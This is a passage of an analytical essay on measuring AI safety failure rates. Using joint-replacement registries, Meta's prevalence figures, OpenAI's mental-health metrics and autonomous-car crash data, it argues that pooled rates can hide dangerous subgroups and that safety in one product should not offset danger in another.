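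The registry has a second way to catch variants that this test might miss. If surgeons report concerns, or if an implant seems to fail in a very specific way, the registry can compare the variant's revisions over time with the average for all knees. It reports the variant if its revisions fall outside the expected range at *p* < 0.001. The strict level makes sense because surgeons' suspicions have already picked the variant out of many.

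The registry has also changed its routine categories. Reed and Wilton's *Executive Summary* describes camouflage as a more significant issue than before and explains that the registry now divides the larger knee brands by design and by whether the surgeon resurfaced the kneecap. The registry divides them further where there are enough cases, particularly after a concern. A classification adopted in 2020 describes each part by features such as material, coating and fixation. The National Joint Registry's *NJR component classification* explains that this lets analysts compare a feature across manufacturers. This works only if manufacturers supply the details, and some still haven't.

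A high failure rate in a small group doesn't always mean the product is at fault. Howard and Wilton discuss the Genesis 2 Oxinium knee, whose patients are on average twelve years younger than those who receive the same design in another metal. Younger patients wear out or loosen their implants more often, and much of the difference in revision rates between the two versions disappeared after adjustment for such factors. A companion app might likewise have more failures because its users are lonelier or more distressed. An adjusted rate is the better guide to whether the app's design is causing the failures, but the unadjusted rate matters more for deciding whether these users are safe, since the developer has chosen to serve them.

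In a later case, the dangerous subset was part of a single line of hip implants. MHRA's *Profemur cobalt chrome modular neck hip replacements* (2025) sorts the affected devices into three risk groups. In the highest-risk group, 8 of 204 devices had fractured (39.2 per 1,000), compared with 1.6 per 1,000 among the 1,188 in the middle group and none of the 833 in the lowest. The rate for the whole line works out at roughly 4.5 per 1,000, but the highest-risk group had about four fifths of the fractures and only 9% of the devices.

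### Where the boundaries could run in AI

An AI developer could divide its conversations by model, app, business customer, safeguard setting, age group, language or length. Every conversation has a value for each of these, so the combinations multiply, as they do for knees. Three products with two safeguard settings, three age groups, ten languages and three lengths make 540 combinations. In the three-product example, the companion app's 100,000 monthly conversations would be spread over 180 of them, an average of about 556 in each.

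Conversations are easier to separate by model or app, which the developer knows, than by the user's age, which it often has to estimate. If the estimate mistakes teenagers for adults, failures in their conversations count toward the adult stratum. Business customers write their own instructions for the model, which is a reason to make each customer a separate stratum, but many will have too little traffic for a test. Grouping conversations by length affects which failure rate to use. If every message has the same small chance of failure, a conversation of 100 messages is about ten times as likely to contain a failure as one of 10. To find out whether long conversations make the model itself less reliable, an evaluator would have to compare failure rates per message.

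Suppose 10% of the assistant's conversations come from a version without an age check, and 1% of conversations in each version are very long. Suppose also that 270 of the assistant's 450 failures occur in very long conversations without the check, and the other 180 are spread evenly over the shorter ones.

| Group within the assistant | Conversations | Failures | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
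| All conversations | 9,000,000 | 450 | 0.5 |
| No age check | 900,000 | 288 | 3.2 |
| Long | 90,000 | 270 | 30 |
| Long and no age check | 9,000 | 270 | 300 |

The assistant passes the product-level test, although this group has more failures than the entire companion app. Splitting conversations by one feature at a time reveals a violation but understates the risk by a factor of ten or more. It could also lead the developer to restrict all long conversations when, as with the knee, only the combination of features is dangerous.

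Safeguard settings matter especially because one model can run with several of them, as OpenAI's Astra does for its selected testers. Suppose the public version of such a model produces 500 working attacks in 10,000,000 requests, and the restricted version produces 5,000 in 10,000. The model's overall rate is 5.5 per 10,000, which is eleven times the public version's rate of 0.5 and about a thousandth of the restricted version's rate. A working attack is a failure in the public version, but in the restricted version it may be what an authorised tester asked for, so the combined count would not measure any one kind of failure.

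### Does the software around a model matter?

Dividing the conversations by product would achieve little if the way a developer packages a model hardly changed its behaviour. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives some evidence that packaging has little effect. It reports 62,808 observations of six models, as they were in February 2026, on four safety benchmarks. Each model ran directly and inside three *scaffolds*, which are programs that call a model several times to complete a task. The choice of scaffold explained 0.4% of the variation in results, compared with 19.3% for the choice of benchmark.

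The comparison is weaker evidence against product-level testing than it seems. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so mixing easy and hard ones produces variation however similar the products are. The 0.4% is also an average over models that reacted in opposite ways. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a task into parts, lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus but raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Yet averaged over all six models, each scaffold improved the result by less than 3 percentage points.

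Some of the apparent effect of scaffolds came from the test. Map-reduce often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which turned them into open questions. On three benchmarks, safety scores for the same questions were 6 to 20 points higher in the open format. On a bias test called BBQ, the score rose from 83.0% to 99.2%. Keeping the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss under map-reduce. Two products can therefore get different scores because their software presents the questions differently, so an evaluator comparing them has to check what the model received.

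Small changes in a product's instructions had larger effects than the scaffold's structure did. An instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ scores by 2.3 points for Claude Opus and 22.0 points for Mistral. An instruction to look for misconceptions improved results on a test of truthfulness. The post's results are a reason to treat versions of a model with different instructions as separate deployments, even if they run on the same software.

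The post goes too far in claiming that no overall safety score from these data is reliable. Its estimate of reliability is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% interval runs up to 0.752, so a fairly reliable score remains possible. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 to build the tests and Opus then scored best, although the main conclusions held without Opus. A more important limit here is that no real users took part. Companion apps and coding tools differ largely in who uses them and for what, and a fixed set of benchmark questions removes that difference.

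### Finding subsets that nobody has named

The evaluator may not know which feature matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem *hidden stratification*. The paper examines software that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. The software's score was the chance that it ranked a random image with the condition above a random image without it. It scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so the software did worst on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

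They described three ways to find such subsets. Experts can list and label the likely ones in advance, reviewers can look for patterns among the errors, or an algorithm can group similar cases and compare the groups' error rates. Experts may overlook a subset, and reviewers can find only the patterns they recognise. An algorithm can find a subset that nobody suspected, but its groups may not correspond to anything a developer could act on.

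Later methods automate more of the search. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) converts each case into a list of numbers that captures its content, groups cases with similar content and similar errors, and describes the groups in words. On 1,235 test problems where the researchers knew the failing subset, Domino found it 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed the subset in most of these tests, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a system has no bad subset.

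A search can also find subsets that fail only by chance. If the companion app were exactly at the threshold, it would have about ten failures a month, and if its conversations were divided into 180 cells, those failures would mostly fall in different cells. A cell with one failure in 556 conversations has an observed rate of 18 per 10,000, so the search would flag nearly ten cells even though none had an unusually high underlying rate. Developers can guard against this by searching one set of conversations and testing the suspicious subsets on another, such as the next month's.

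### What subgroup guarantees cover

*Subgroup auditing* checks a large collection of groups, including combinations of features, instead of a short list. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* after observing that a system can treat men and women alike, and each ethnic group alike, while treating some combination of the two badly. Applied to failure rates, their condition requires that for every group in the collection

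*w* × |*r* − *R*| ≤ γ,

where *w* is the group's share of the conversations, *r* its failure rate, *R* the pooled rate and γ the permitted gap. The multiplication by *w* makes the condition achievable with limited data, but it also weakens the protection of small groups. For the companion app, the left side is 0.01 × (20 − 0.67), or 0.19 per 10,000. An audit with γ set at 0.2 would pass it. In general a group's rate can differ from the pooled rate by up to γ/*w*, the same weakness as in a guarantee about the average. A safety rule would need a cap on *r* itself for every group above a minimum size.

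The number of groups is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. For bounds that hold for *m* groups at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the rule of three's 30,000 failure-free conversations to

ln(*m*/0.05) × 10,000 conversations per group,

or about 93,000 for 540 groups and 168,000 for a million. The groups can overlap, so one conversation counts towards many of them. But each group still needs its own 93,000 or 168,000 conversations, and a rare combination may never have them. Computation is a further obstacle. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst group can be intractable even for simple kinds of groups, so practical audits rely on search methods that may miss it.

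*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a stricter form of calibration for risk predictions. Suppose a program estimates each conversation's chance of failure. It is calibrated if, among conversations it gives a 1% chance, about 1% fail. It is multicalibrated if this also holds, within a small tolerance, inside every group in a chosen collection. A program that gave every conversation the pooled rate of 0.67 per 10,000 would be calibrated overall but badly wrong about the companion app.

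The method looks for a group in which predictions at some level are wrong on average, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. If it corrects only sets that contain at least a share *w* of conversations and have an average error of at least *d*, each correction lowers the mean squared error of the predictions by at least *wd*². Squared error can't fall below zero, so the method needs at most 1/(*wd*²) corrections.

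For rare failures, this guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. A tolerance of 1 percentage point equals 100 failures per 10,000, which is a hundred times the threshold in the example and five times the companion app's rate. With a tolerance of 1 per 10,000 and a minimum share of 1%, the upper bound on the number of corrections is ten billion. The actual number may be lower, but the theory doesn't settle how much work the method would take in practice. The extra work may also be unnecessary. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen et al., 2024) tested models on tables, images and text and found that those with good overall calibration were often close to multicalibrated already. The method also corrects only predictions, so the companion app would still fail 200 times a month, although the developer would know where to expect the failures.

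### Choosing the strata

The evaluator should fix the main strata before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer can choose a division in which everything passes, and a critic can pick out a stratum that looks bad by chance. The joint registry does this with its routine categories of brand, design and kneecap. A similar list for AI could start with products and split them where users or safeguards differ. That would separate the companion app's phone version from its web version, which has no age check. Versions that differ only in colour scheme or price could stay together, unless the price brings in different users.

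The required size of a stratum depends on what the evaluator wants to prove. If each of the app's two versions has 50,000 conversations per month, ten failures in a version prove a violation and at most one proves compliance, at the 5% level used earlier. The 9,000 long assistant conversations without an age check are too few to prove compliance, even with no failures, but four failures would be enough to prove a violation, and there were 270. A small stratum with a plausible danger is therefore worth monitoring for violations before it is large enough to certify as compliant. To certify it, the evaluator could combine four months of data, provided that the model and safeguards stayed the same.

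Evaluators should be able to add a stratum in response to reports of harm. The registry's second route is a useful model because it starts from complaints or an unusual kind of failure and then applies a strict statistical test. If several families reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm in long late-night conversations, an evaluator could define that group and test it on conversations from outside the reports. Merging two strata needs more supervision than splitting one, because a developer could redraw its product lines to hide a failure.

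A stratum that an evaluator adds because of such reports will often have too little data for a verdict at first. The NexGen knee had too little data in 2014, when the regulator closed the matter, and the registry didn't report it again for seven years. An AI regulator could instead keep the stratum open and schedule further tests in advance, for example after every additional 30,000 conversations, with a stricter significance level for each test to account for the repeated testing.

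## What happened when companies reported one rate for many users or services?

The joint registry could compare combinations of knee parts because it had a record of every operation. For social media, chatbots and automated cars, the company usually has the full record, while outsiders see a few overall rates. Each of these fields has produced both a reassuring overall figure and a much more worrying one. Pooling explains some of the gaps between these figures. Other gaps arise because the figures use different denominators or definitions of failure, so a breakdown by age or product wouldn't close them.

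### Meta's prevalence figure

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports how often people see content that breaks its rules. It calls this figure *prevalence*:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views of content

A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views showed violating content. To estimate it, Meta samples views and has people label the content shown in each. For some violations, it samples more heavily where violations are more likely, as in the stratified designs described earlier. It publishes a 95% confidence range, or only an upper limit if the violation is very rare.

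Counting views gives more weight to widely seen content. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample, and compares the method to testing air for pollution. The sample also includes content that Meta's detection systems missed. This is an advantage over measuring the share of removed posts that software found before any user complained. That share had passed 97% for hate speech by 2021, but it doesn't account for posts that stayed up. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) makes this point and calls prevalence "the most important metric".

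In the third quarter of 2021, the prevalence of bullying and harassment was 0.14% to 0.15% on Facebook and 0.05% to 0.06% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021). Meta reports the two services separately, but each figure combines users of all ages and countries and excludes private messages on Messenger and Instagram. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021), the figures cover only cases that Meta could judge without more information, such as a report from the victim.

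Changes in labelling can move the figure too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.09% to 0.11% in late 2025, up from 0.06% to 0.07% a quarter earlier. Meta attributes the apparent rise of about half to better training and procedures for its sample labellers. If a rule had set the limit at 0.08%, Instagram would have gone from passing to failing without any change in what its users saw. The earlier figure was probably too low, so Instagram would have passed by mistake.

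### What teenagers reported in 2021

A few months before Meta published the bullying figures, it surveyed almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of harm, from 27 June to 8 July 2021, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who had returned as a consultant, worked on the survey and sent the results to Meta's leaders that October.

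In the first results for users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said they had been the target of bullying in the past seven days and 24.4% that they had received unwanted advances, according to the news site Rappler. After Meta's researchers revised the results, the figure for unwanted sexual advances fell to 13%, according to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), and 26% of users under 16 had a bad experience from witnessing hostility over race, religion or identity. Claims Journal (2026) reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, a result that became public through a court filing in February 2026.

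The survey also showed that a failure count based on complaints to Meta would have missed almost all of users' bad experiences. Bejar (2023) told the US Senate that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, that 1% of those reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it and about one would get the content taken down.

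Meta objected to the use of these results. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. According to Shepparton News, he later added that the figure on sexual images came from a survey of users' experiences, not a review of posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic".

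These objections have some merit. People misremember when something happened, and those with bad experiences may be more likely to answer. The revision from 24.4% to 13% shows how much the result depended on the analysis. The survey's definitions were also broad. Its bullying question, as reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, counted being insulted, disrespected or left out. But the lack of a definition matters less for unwanted advances than for most harms, because the recipient is the one who knows whether an advance was unwanted. The survey could also include private messages, which prevalence omits.

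### Why 0.05% and 13% can both be right

A small share of views can affect a large share of users, because each user sees many posts. If a share *p* of views shows violating content and a user has *v* views in a week, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵛ,

assuming that violations are spread evenly and independently. With the middle of Instagram's bullying range, 0.055%, the results are as follows.

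| Views per week | Chance of seeing at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 250 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 42% |
| 5,000 | 94% |

The calculation uses invented numbers of views and covers seeing bullying, not being its target. Still, it shows that 5 or 6 violations per 10,000 views, when counted per user instead of per view, could mean that a large part of the audience sees a violation every week. In practice violations cluster, so fewer users see them than the calculation suggests, and those users see more of them.

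The two measures also count different things, so even a perfectly accurate prevalence figure for teenagers would leave out some bad experiences. It would miss a teenager who feels worse after looking at other people's holiday photographs, because the photographs break no rule. It would also miss a sexual message from a stranger, which may break the rules, because prevalence doesn't include private messages.

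Pooling across ages could add to the gap if teenagers see more violating content than adults. According to an internal Meta presentation from June 2023, "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults". *Integrity* is Meta's term for its work against harmful content and behaviour. The statement, which became evidence in a New Mexico court, supports the idea that teenagers fare worse but doesn't show how large the difference is.

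The same court heard that Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024 and 1,030,640 adult users, so teenagers were about 16% of the total. If they also had 16% of the views, then by the masking formula, an overall prevalence of 0.10% means the prevalence in their views could be as high as 0.63%. The true prevalence among teenagers is probably far below that bound, but the published figure is consistent with it.

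Meta could narrow the range without a separate study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a method that produces daily estimates and breaks a single sample down into many segments. With simple random sampling, Meta would need about 384,000 labelled views to get a range of 0.09% to 0.11%. If teenagers had 16% of the views, about 61,000 of the labelled views would be theirs. If their prevalence were also 0.10%, their range would be about 0.075% to 0.125%, which is wider but still easily narrow enough to detect a prevalence among teenagers of twice the average.

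The breakdown would depend on knowing who is a teenager. Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, reported that Bejar told a federal jury in August 2026 that his research had found "tens of thousands" of children under 13 on Instagram, which doesn't allow them. Children who give a false age are counted in an older age group or among the adults, so their bad experiences count toward the wrong group's rate.

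### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to young users. In the first phase of the trial, a jury decided whether the company had misled them about the risks. The size of the penalty depended on which users were counted. The state asked for more than $2 billion, according to *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026). It based this on an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18 and the maximum of $5,000 for each of two kinds of violation. The judge told the jury to count only people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. The jury counted 75,000 violations, which came to $375 million.

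In the second phase, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated 6 August, concluded that it had. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment, and imposed obligations on the company for five years.

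The judge found Meta's enforcement reports, which contain the prevalence figures, insufficient to disclose the risks to young users, partly because the reports were hard to find. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of its website that holds them, and app users had to go through several menus. The judge also relied on expert witness Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems" and not how common those problems are.

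Lubin's criticism applies fully to Meta's counts of removed posts, since Meta can remove only what it or its users find. It applies less to prevalence, which comes from a sample of views and includes posts that detection missed, though prevalence still depends on Meta's rules and labels and on which parts of the service Meta samples. The broader finding holds even if Lubin's criticism is too simple a reason for it, because a teenager can't learn from the published figure how often people of the same age receive sexual advances.

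The court's remedy mainly made information more visible. Meta has to show a screen with links to its safety pages and its reports at least once a week to users under 18 and once a month to adults. The court did not rule on whether one rate may cover users of all ages, and its order doesn't require a separate prevalence figure for teenagers.

The judge did separate Meta's services when deciding where the obligations apply. Facebook and Instagram recommend content and people to their users, while WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, doesn't. The court found that WhatsApp was not a contributing cause of the nuisance and left it out of the orders. It separated the services by how each could cause harm, which is also a good way to choose strata, and didn't compare their failure rates.

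On another point, the court combined the two services, limiting users under 18 to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together. Separate 90-hour limits would have allowed 180 hours in total. Pooling makes this limit stricter, as it does any cap on a count, and it makes sense because the hours add up for the same teenager.

Any measure of content would miss some of the harm at issue, which could occur even if every post a user saw complied with the rules. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours likely to displace sleep.

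Meta's five years of obligations pause during an appeal if it posts a bond. Later in August, Meta settled with nearly all other states, but not Florida, and agreed to stronger child-safety measures. Broadband Breakfast's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that settlement at $18 billion, while Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) puts it at $17.1 billion. The $25 billion in both titles comes from a different New Mexico case, about Facebook's handling of personal data. When Meta said in October that it expected to win on appeal, it was referring to that ruling, not the judgment on young users.

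### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

In its figures on emotional reliance for October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The company, month and method were the same for both estimates, so the difference shows the effect of the denominator. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the suicide figures given earlier (0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages), which also differ in the indicators they count.

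The link between the two figures is simple. Let *a* be the share of users with such signs, *k* the average number of messages with signs among those users, and *m* the average number of messages per user across the whole service. Then

share of messages = *a* × *k*/*m*

For emotional reliance, *k*/*m* is 0.03/0.15, or 0.2. If the average user had 50 messages a week, an affected user would have 10 that showed signs of attachment. The message figure is lower because affected users also discuss other things, and because one message is enough to count a user.

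The user figure is better for estimating how many people may need help, which for emotional reliance is 1,500 in every million users. The message figure is more useful for planning how much material a safety team has to screen, but it is easier to dilute. If the same ChatGPT users sent the same messages of concern and twice as many other messages, the message figure would fall from 0.03% to about 0.015%, while the user figure would stay at 0.15%.

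The choice matters even more when people use some products more heavily than others. In the three-product example, the companion app fails forty times as often per conversation as the assistant. Suppose the assistant has 1,000,000 monthly users who each have nine conversations a month, and the companion app has 2,000 who each have fifty. If every failure affects a different user, 0.045% of the assistant's users and 10% of the companion app's users experience a failure each month, which is a more than two hundredfold difference.

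All of these percentages are uncertain because the events are rare. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will flag about 0.23% of all users. More than four in ten of those flags will be false. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement can affect them considerably. It also notes that some users appear in more than one category, so adding up the categories would count them more than once.

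### Why the test score can't be multiplied by the share of users

OpenAI also tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the model behaved as desired in 91% of them. It isn't valid to multiply the 9% that failed by the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal intent and conclude that about 1.4 in 10,000 users receive a bad response each week.

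OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Suppose 5% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as the test, and the model fails in 9% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall failure rate would be 0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.9%, which is about a tenth of the rate on the test.

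The multiplication also mixes units. The 9% refers to test cases, while the 0.15% refers to people, who may have several conversations a week. Someone who has ten has ten chances of receiving a bad response, so the share of users affected could be higher than the failure rate per conversation. The product could therefore be too high or too low, and there isn't enough published data to tell which.

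Defining a bad response is also difficult. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, so if one clinician approved of every response a model gave, another would still judge about a quarter of them to be bad.

The tests are more useful for comparing models, and for comparing subjects within one model. OpenAI reported three separate scores.

| Difficult conversations about | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
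|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Simple average | 51% | 93% |

If OpenAI had published only the earlier model's 51% average, readers would not have known that the model complied in barely a quarter of conversations about psychosis and mania. The breakdown matters less for the updated model because its three scores are close together.

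OpenAI reports how much failure rates in real traffic changed, but not the rates themselves. It estimates that responses falling short of the desired behaviour on self-harm and suicide became 65% less common. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and only one of those final rates might meet a safety threshold. OpenAI also doesn't break the figures down by age, although teenagers and adults may need different safeguards.

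To fill the gap, reviewers would have to read a random sample of real conversations that show signs of suicidal intent. If about 300 conversations contained no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A separate bound for teenagers would require another 300 conversations with teenagers. The number of reviews is small, but finding the conversations and protecting users' privacy could be much harder than reading them.

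### Why miles have to match

Operators of automated cars measure exposure in miles, but some miles are much riskier than others. City streets have many junctions and pedestrians, which motorways don't have. A comparison with human drivers can therefore make automated cars look safer or more dangerous than they are, as these invented figures show.

| Driver | Crashes per million motorway miles | Crashes per million city miles | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate | Human rate for the same mix of miles |
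|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Driverless taxi | none driven | 3.0 | 0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Driver-assistance system | 1.2 | 4.5 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The driverless taxi crashes less often than human drivers on the only roads it uses, and the driver-assistance system crashes more often than they do on both kinds of road. The overall rates make the taxi look more dangerous than a human driver and the driver-assistance system look safer. The last column corrects this by applying the human rates to each system's own mix of miles.

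Location matters for the same reason, since a company may start in a city with wide streets and little rain. Lin and colleagues describe a checklist for researchers to use in such studies, which includes matching crash outcomes and mileage and accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions. They point to a 2024 study that compared the crashes of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. They consider it stronger evidence than raw crash counts, but its conclusions apply only to conditions like those in which the cars drove.

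Public records can't replace such a study. California has published *disengagements*, cases in which an automated car under test stopped driving itself or its human driver took over. But companies chose different routes and vehicles, and the reports left out tests outside the state, on private roads and in simulation. A company that tested on hard routes could look worse than a cautious company with an inferior system. Some national crash reports are incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about crashes involving their cars.

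Severe crashes are too rare for a company to split its mileage into many categories and still measure a reliable rate for each. If humans had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The Waymo study covered 7.14 million miles, about 2% of that. Showing this separately for motorways and city streets would take about 300 million miles on each.

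### School buses and supervised driving

A fleet with a low crash rate can also have a dangerous driving pattern that seldom causes crashes. Waymo's cars have driven past school buses that had stopped for children, and the company recalled its software as a result. A crash study doesn't count such a violation unless the car hits something. Breaking the crash rate down by city or road type wouldn't reveal the problem either, because violations that don't end in a crash aren't in the numerator.

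Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, meets 2,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 20 of them. That is one violation per 500,000 miles, which sounds rare, but it is also 1% of the stopped buses the cars met. The second rate is the useful one for this hazard, because the fleet's motorway miles don't endanger a child getting off a bus. To calculate it, the operator would have to record how many stopped buses its cars met.

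A single crash rate can mislead when a company offers both supervised and driverless cars, as Tesla does, because the services differ. In Tesla's supervised system, a human driver watches the road and is expected to intervene, so the crash rate describes the human and the software together. If the software alone would crash 20 times per million miles and the driver prevented 95% of those crashes, the recorded rate would be one per million miles. Removing the driver could raise the rate twentyfold without any change to the software.

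Adding the two services together would hide this almost completely. If, to use invented figures, supervised cars had 1,000 crashes in 1 billion miles and driverless cars had 5 in 1 million, the combined rate would be 1,005 crashes in 1,001 million miles, or 1.004 per million. The driverless cars would crash five times as often per mile but raise the company's rate by less than half a percent. Tesla's record for supervised driving therefore can't establish how safe its robotaxis are, however many miles it covers.

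The robotaxi fleet's own record would be the right evidence, though there would be little of it at first. Five crashes in a million miles are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6 to 11.7 per million, at 95% confidence. Combining a small fleet's data with a large one's makes the estimate look more precise, but it then mostly reflects the large fleet's service.

### Which gaps would a breakdown close?

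Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of what operational data must establish before anyone uses them to compare systems. It defines the capability, the exposure, the conditions the claim covers, how the data arise, and who has access to them. The evaluator starts with the claim and then looks for suitable data. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a real system, but it helps to separate the causes of the gaps in these cases.

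| Figures that seem to conflict | Main differences | Would a breakdown by group or service close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's prevalence and the teen survey | Views or users, broken rules or bad experiences, all ages or 13 to 15 | Partly, if teenagers see more violations |
| ChatGPT's shares of users and messages | The denominator and, for suicide, the indicators | No |
| ChatGPT's test failures and real use | Deliberately difficult or ordinary conversations | No, it takes a sample of real use |
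| Waymo's crash rate and the school-bus violations | Crashes or traffic violations, miles or encounters | No, someone has to count the violations |
| Tesla's supervised and driverless cars | With or without a human driver | Yes, with a separate record for each |

The case for separate measurement is therefore clearest in the last situation, where two services with different safeguards are measured using the same event and denominator. The gap between 0.67 and 20 per 10,000 in the three-product example is of this kind. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. A regulator that responded to the Instagram survey by requiring prevalence for each age group would get a better figure but still learn nothing about private messages.

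Outsiders can't produce any of these breakdowns without the companies' data. Lin and colleagues still see a use for what operators publish, because the study of Waymo needed the company's mileage. They recommend openness about definitions and methods, independent replication where possible, and controlled access for auditors.

They also recommend deciding what to record before a system goes into use. A developer can relabel old conversations if it still has them, but it can't recover age estimates it never made or count stopped buses its cars never logged. For the companion app, the developer would have to record from the first day which version each user had, whether the age check was on and how many conversations each person had. Otherwise, an evaluator trying to calculate the failure rate for teenagers a year later might have 200 failures but no total number of conversations to divide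 them by.

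## When may a good record in one place offset a bad one in another?

Even with complete records for every product, a regulator would have to decide whether safety in one can make up for danger in another. Regulators of older industries allow this for some harms and forbid it for others. In the United States, a car maker can offset a model that burns a lot of fuel with one that burns little, but good brakes on one model can't make up for faulty brakes on another.

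### The case for pooling

The premises of the argument for offsetting are that total harm is what matters, that a unit of harm counts the same wherever it falls, and that a company free to choose where to reduce harm will prevent more of it for the same money.

The third premise is the usual economic argument for *cap and trade*, in which a government limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. *Climate Cap and Trade and Pollution Hot Spots* explains that such programmes are more efficient than mandates because they let each company decide how to cut its own emissions, and companies differ in what they know and can do. Suppose preventing a failure costs the developer $2,500 in the assistant and $10,000 in the companion app. With $1 million, it could prevent 400 failures in the assistant or 100 in the app, so a rule that made it spend the money on the app would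 leave 300 more failures.

The cheapest reductions could instead be in the companion app. If an age check there prevented 100 failures for $50,000, a developer trying to reduce failures at the lowest cost would start with the app. But the company in the example already passes the pooled threshold, so the threshold gives it no reason to look for reductions or pay for them.

The first premise supports a cap on total harm better than it supports a pooled rate, because adding safer deployments to the pool can lower the rate without reducing the total.

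The second premise can fail even for someone who cares only about total harm. A lonely user's tenth harmful conversation may do more damage than another person's first. If so, concentrating the same number of failures on fewer people increases the harm, and counting all failures equally would not show the increase.

### The case against

People exposed to a high risk don't benefit when other people are safer. The developer saves money by fixing the product that is cheaper to fix, and it could in principle use those savings to compensate the app's users, but a pooled threshold doesn't require it to.

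The people exposed to the risk may not have consented to it either. Adults who choose a companion app arguably accept some danger, and this objection is weaker if the developer publishes the app's own failure rate. If it publishes only the pooled rate, those adults have agreed to a risk thirty times lower than the one they face. The case for consent is weaker for children, and for bystanders, who never chose the product.

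High-risk products also often serve vulnerable people. Users who are lonely or distressed may find it harder to recognise bad advice or stop using the app, so offsetting would add to a disadvantage they already have. This isn't true of every high-risk product. The authorised testers of a restricted cybersecurity model, for example, are presumably experts.

A defender of pooling can reply that the 300 additional failures in the assistant harm real people too. Nobody can name those people or the app's 200 victims in advance. The two groups differ in the risk each person faced beforehand, which was small for the assistant's users and large for the app's. The disagreement is therefore about whether people have a claim to protection from high risk that goes beyond their share of the total harm. If they do, a separate limit for the app is justified even if it leads to some additional failures elsewhere,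 though not any number of them. Spending $1 million to prevent one failure in the app instead of 400 in the assistant would be hard to defend.

### How fleet averages work

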